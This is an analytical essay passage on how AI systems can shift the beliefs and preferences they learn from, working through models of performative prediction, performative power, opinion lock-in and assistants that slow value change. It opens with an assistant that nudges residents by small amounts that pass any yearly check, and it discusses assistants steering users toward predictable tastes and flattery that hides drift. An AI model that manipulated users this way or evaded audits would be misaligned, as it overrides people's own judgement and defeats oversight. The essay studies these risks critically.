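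The assistant never leaned by more than 2 points, so an inspector checking it in any one year would have found that it closely matched local opinion. Support kept rising because the developers treated each year's answers as new information about the residents, although those answers partly repeated what the assistant had told the residents.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this kind of loop a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

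Write θ for a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues define two properties:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on D(θ), the data it produced itself. Retraining it would give back the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

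A stable model is the counterpart of a self-confirming outcome, because it fits the people it helped to shape. It isn't necessarily a good model, as we can see by adapting the paper's example of a biased coin. Suppose 70 per cent of people in the east of a town and 30 per cent in the west support a new stadium. An app publishes a forecast of support for each side. For every 10 points that a forecast is above or below 50, actual support on that side moves 2 points in the same direction. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and people's views, counting each supporter as 1 and each opponent as 0.

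| Forecast, east and west (%) | Actual support, east and west (%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 | 0.250 |
| 70 and 30 | 74 and 26 | 0.194 |
| 75 and 25 | 75 and 25 | 0.188 |
| 83 and 17 | 77 and 23 | 0.183 |

If the developers start with a forecast of 70 and 30 and keep retraining, they get 74 and 26, then 74.8 and 25.2, and end up at 75 and 25, the only stable forecast. But a forecast of 83 and 17 has the lowest error, even though it is wrong by about 7 points on each side. This is because the app, by exaggerating the difference, makes residents within each side more alike and therefore easier to predict.

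Neither forecast is necessarily good for the town. If residents mainly want to avoid a split between east and west, the best of the four forecasts is 50 and 50, which is also the least accurate. Retraining would never lead the developers to it, because they train the system to minimise its error, which doesn't measure division.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the error function has a suitable shape and people don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. If these conditions fail, retraining may never settle on one model. In the stadium example, if support moved 12 points for every 10-point change in the forecast, each retraining would push the forecast further in the same direction until it hit 0 or 100.

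Stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions, but they can be far apart in general. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point this out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* and develop methods for finding the optimal model directly. Those methods make sense for a traffic forecast, where everyone may benefit if drivers become more predictable. In a system that aggregates preferences, using them would mean choosing the forecast of 83 and 17 because of its effect on people.

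### How far a firm can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned the size of such effects into a measure of a company's power. For each change the company could make to its algorithm, we ask how far the change would move the average participant. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

P = max over actions f of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)).

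Here z(u) is some fact about person u, such as how many minutes of political video she watches, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the company took action f. (The paper uses a supremum, which also covers cases where no single action gives the largest value.) If a video app could make three changes, which would shift political viewing by an average of 1, 4 and 9 minutes a day, its power over political viewing is 9 minutes a day. An outsider who can measure the effect of only one change still learns that the power is at least as large as that effect.

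The measure matters for repeated aggregation because it limits what a company can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues show that a company with little power can do almost as well by learning from the data it already has as by steering people, but one with a lot of power may do much better by moving them towards behaviour that suits it. In their simple market model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to bring it to zero.

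People can watch more political video without preferring it, so performative power is at best indirect evidence about preferences. The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* argues that performative power usually involves some change of values, and gives the example of a personal assistant that has to predict what its user wants to eat. Its predictions will be right more often if she comes to want a burger and fries every time.

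A researcher who replied to the essay doubted that systems always gain by making people predictable. Clickbait, for example, may make a reader harder to predict later. The reply also objected that performative power measures influence only one step ahead, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning can plan a change in someone's values over many steps. That seems right, so a company with little power over any single day's choices could still have a lot over a year.

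### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues study a loop in which people and an AI model become too sure of each other's views. One AI model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes her own noisy measurement and hears the model's estimate, which combines what everyone told it at the previous step.

She mistakenly treats the model's estimate as independent of her own, although her view went into it. She therefore counts her earlier evidence again and becomes more confident, the model learns her more confident view, and its next estimate reflects that view back to her. λ1 is the weight the model gives each person's stated view, and λ2 is the weight each person gives the model's estimate. A weight of 1 means taking a view at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as informative as stated.

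We can see where the threshold comes from by following some confidence around the loop. The model adds up the confidence of N − 1 people, each multiplied by λ1. Each person then takes in the total, multiplied by λ2. One round trip therefore multiplies the confidence by

(N − 1)λ1λ2.

If this is below 1, the echo fades and people's measurements eventually lead them to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while genuine evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh all later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs then settle on a false value with probability 1. Their theorem as printed uses the symbol for a person's private estimate, but the proof concerns the view she holds after listening to the model. The average of her own measurements alone would still approach the truth.

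Take N = 101 with both weights at 0.1. There are 100 people, and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. At that point the paper's result still has beliefs reaching the truth, though its simulations show people becoming overconfident on the way. Small changes in trust make a large difference from here:

| Both trust weights | Multiplier per round trip | Weight of one old piece of evidence after 20 round trips |
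|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.015 times the original |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | the same as the original |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 45 times the original |

With 10,000 users, weights just above 0.01 would be enough for lock-in, and the threshold would be even lower for a chatbot with millions of users. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so a large user base doesn't necessarily make lock-in unavoidable. Lock-in also depends on nobody correcting for the repetition, and both fact-checking and knowledge the model gets from outside its users' opinions would work against it.

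### Simulated agents and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues simulated a version of the loop in natural language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an authority that read the group's opinions and advised each person. On all four topics they tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, the average rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9.

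It is hard to know how much of this the loop caused. The instructions told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, forbade them to call the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance, which would discourage anyone from settling in the middle. The simulated people received no new evidence, and one language model played every part. The simulation shows that opinions can collapse in this way, but real people also argue with their friends and read the news, so they may behave differently.

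The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics or religion. If new versions of a model learn from users and repeat their ideas back to them, variety should fall over time, and faster after each new version.

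The first prediction was poorly supported, because variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The second was better supported. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates the researchers could study. Other measures of variety gave broadly similar results for two of those updates and unclear results for the third. When the researchers tracked the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

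The drops may have other explanations. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to another, or something else may have changed around the dates of the updates. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised trials. Less variety in messages also doesn't necessarily mean less variety in preferences, since someone who asks a chatbot about fewer moral questions this month may have the same values as last month.

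### What carries over from facts to preferences

In Qiu and colleagues' model, people estimate a number that has a true value, so they can lock in an error. If a town comes to prefer a stadium to a park, there may be no fact for it to be wrong about. We therefore can't use the threshold of 1 to predict when a population's preferences will lock in.

It applies more directly to the beliefs behind those preferences. If residents want a bus lane because they think it will save them ten minutes, that belief could become locked in, and their support for the lane would be locked in with it.

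An aggregator can also overcount independent judgements. If 60 residents support a policy, it may treat their support as 60 separate judgements. But if an assistant gave 20 of them the same argument, then learned from their support that the argument was popular, the total overstates how many people reached that view independently. The total may still be the right basis for a vote, because each resident is entitled to one whatever her reasons, but it is weaker evidence that the policy is good.

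Preferences may be harder to correct than estimates. In the model, people keep taking measurements that don't depend on what anyone believes. The nearest equivalent for a preference is living with the result, but people may get used to it. On the other hand, a preference can change for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as boredom, which the model doesn't account for.

### Assistants that pull users towards their past values

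In Qiu and colleagues' model, people become too sure of what they have heard. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev and colleagues study assistants that slow changes in people's values. Each person's assistant learns her values from her past behaviour and keeps treating her as if she still held them, which pulls her back towards those values.

The model represents values as positions in a space. V is the user's values, M is her assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. If we ignore social influence and chance, they change over time according to

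dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The user learns from her circumstances at rate w, while the assistant pulls her towards M with strength α and updates M at rate λ. Suppose her circumstances change at a constant speed v. After a while, V and M also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind her circumstances.

1. For M to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v. The assistant's picture is therefore v/λ behind the user.
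2. The assistant pulls the user backwards with a force of α times that distance, or αv/λ.
3. To move forwards at speed v despite this pull, the user needs w(E − V) = v + αv/λ. Her lag behind her circumstances is therefore

E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w.

With v = 0.01, w = 0.1, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the assistant's picture is 0.2 behind the user, and she is 0.01 × (1 + 4)/0.1 = 0.5 behind her circumstances. Without the assistant she would be only 0.1 behind. Circumstances move 0.01 per step, so she is 50 steps behind with the assistant and would be 10 steps behind without it. The paper's formula for her gap, −v(α + λ)/(λw), gives −0.5, which is negative because she is behind.

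The distance between the user and her assistant's picture of her, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. A stronger pull makes her lag further behind the world, but the assistant seems to understand her as well as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, people use an assistant less if its picture of them is out of date, so a user whose values have fallen behind along with the picture has no reason to leave. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the distance between her and the picture.

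### Slow recovery and slow institutions

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, adding chance and social influence. The users did worse as the assistants' pull grew stronger. They also took longer to recover from a sudden change in circumstances, especially when a strong pull (α above 0.25) was combined with slow learning (λ below 0.1).

In one run lasting 150 steps, a large shock arrived at step 30. A population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 recovered so slowly that it seemed stuck and kept using its assistants heavily. The paper proves that the effects of any single shock eventually fade. With its default learning rates (λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the equations above imply that about 37 per cent of the gap remains after 120 steps when α is 0.5, and about 6 per cent when α is 0.1. The delay may still be serious if a step is a year and people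 have to live through it.

The delay can also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, laws and customs partly follow the population's average values, at rate κ. The speed at which circumstances change then falls from v to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ is 0.1 and the other numbers are unchanged, institutions that follow people cut the speed to a half even without assistants, and to a sixth with assistants. In this model, a government that listens closely to its citizens passes on whatever delay the assistants have caused.

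The proposed remedy is to lower α when the user is far from the values that suit her circumstances, and return it to normal once she has caught up. Lowering α alone isn't enough, because the assistant keeps its old picture and pulls her back towards it when α rises again. In the simulations, it worked better to also speed up the assistant's learning while α was low.

To do this, however, the assistant has to know E, and that is much of what people disagree about. The model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values, and scores people by how close they are to it. Suppose a government begins to reward hostility to a minority. Someone who quickly adopted that hostility would score higher than someone whose assistant kept reminding her of her old tolerance. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that attachment to past values might protect people in such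 cases. They also accept that a real system would need a substitute for E. If designers used people's satisfaction, the system could influence that too.

The lag formula measures how much an assistant delays change. We need a separate argument to decide whether the change was worth making.

### How quickly a system should relearn

The lag formula implies that developers should update quickly. If λ were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the user in the example would be 0.2 behind her circumstances instead of 0.5. But Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a model of learning about facts.

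In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person receives one piece of information at the start, then learns from other people and from a shared AI system trained on everyone's current beliefs. If the system updates too quickly, it mostly learns what people in social groups have already repeated to one another, and feeds that back to them. They found that if the system updates slowly enough, some range of training weights reliably improves learning across different social networks, but above a certain speed no range does.

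The models give different results for slow updating because they rest on different assumptions about where new information comes from. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, no new information arrives after the start, so a system that updates slowly preserves what people knew before they influenced each other. The world keeps changing in Tomašev and colleagues' model, so a slow system preserves values that no longer suit current conditions.

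Other researchers have looked for methods that stop retraining from overshooting. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one that slows retraining and prevents large jumps between versions. This can help a system settle, though possibly on the wrong thing.

A developer would like to update the system quickly when people's lives have changed and slowly when the system has changed what they want, but either cause could produce the same shift in their answers. Frequently sampling a held-out group would help to separate the two causes, if the system hasn't already influenced that group. The problem is pressing because, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, developers can update an AI system in days, while laws, skills and customs take months or years to change.

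### One shared system or many personal ones

Giving each person a separate assistant makes one kind of lock-in much less likely. In Qiu and colleagues' model, if every trust weight is 0.2 and 100 people share a system, the multiplier is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, far above the threshold. If each person instead has an assistant that learns only from them, the multiplier is 0.04 and the feedback dies out.

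A loop between one person and her assistant can still lock in, but only if the two weights multiply to more than 1, which means at least one side gives more weight to the other's view than to its own evidence. If she gives the assistant's view a weight of 1.5 and it gives hers 0.8, the product is 1.2, which is over the threshold. Qiu and colleagues describe personalisation as shrinking the echo chamber to one person. Even so, 100 people with different errors are better placed than 100 people who share the same error, because they can notice that they disagree.

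Acemoglu and colleagues also favour smaller systems, but for communities or topics rather than individuals. In every environment they considered, systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning. Replacing these with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic, because errors about one topic could then spread to others.

The case for personal assistants is weaker when we look at influence on a single user. Hardt and colleagues found that personalisation increases a firm's power, which suggests that an assistant that knows one person well could influence her more than a general one could. Persuasion experiments with real people have so far found little extra effect from personalising arguments, but they tested single conversations, not years of acquaintance. In the lag example, the user trails her circumstances by 0.5, and her personal assistant accounts for 0.4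 of that. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, talking to other people doesn't reduce the average lag if everyone faces the same circumstances, because the other people lag too.

Personal assistants may also be less separate than they look. Tomašev and colleagues consider a company that trains all its assistants partly towards one fixed set of values. Suppose the company's values are at 0 and it serves two groups whose circumstances suit values of +1 and −1, with α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and w = 0.1 as before. If the company's values influence each assistant's picture as strongly as its own user does, each picture settles halfway between its user's values and 0, and the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The difference between the groups halves, even though every assistant is personal and the groups never meet.

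Assistants that train on each other's output can have a similar effect without any central set of values. If they learn from one another faster than from their users, their representations of different people converge, and this makes the users more alike. A town whose residents use 100 different assistants could then be much like a town with one, depending on who trained those assistants and on what data.
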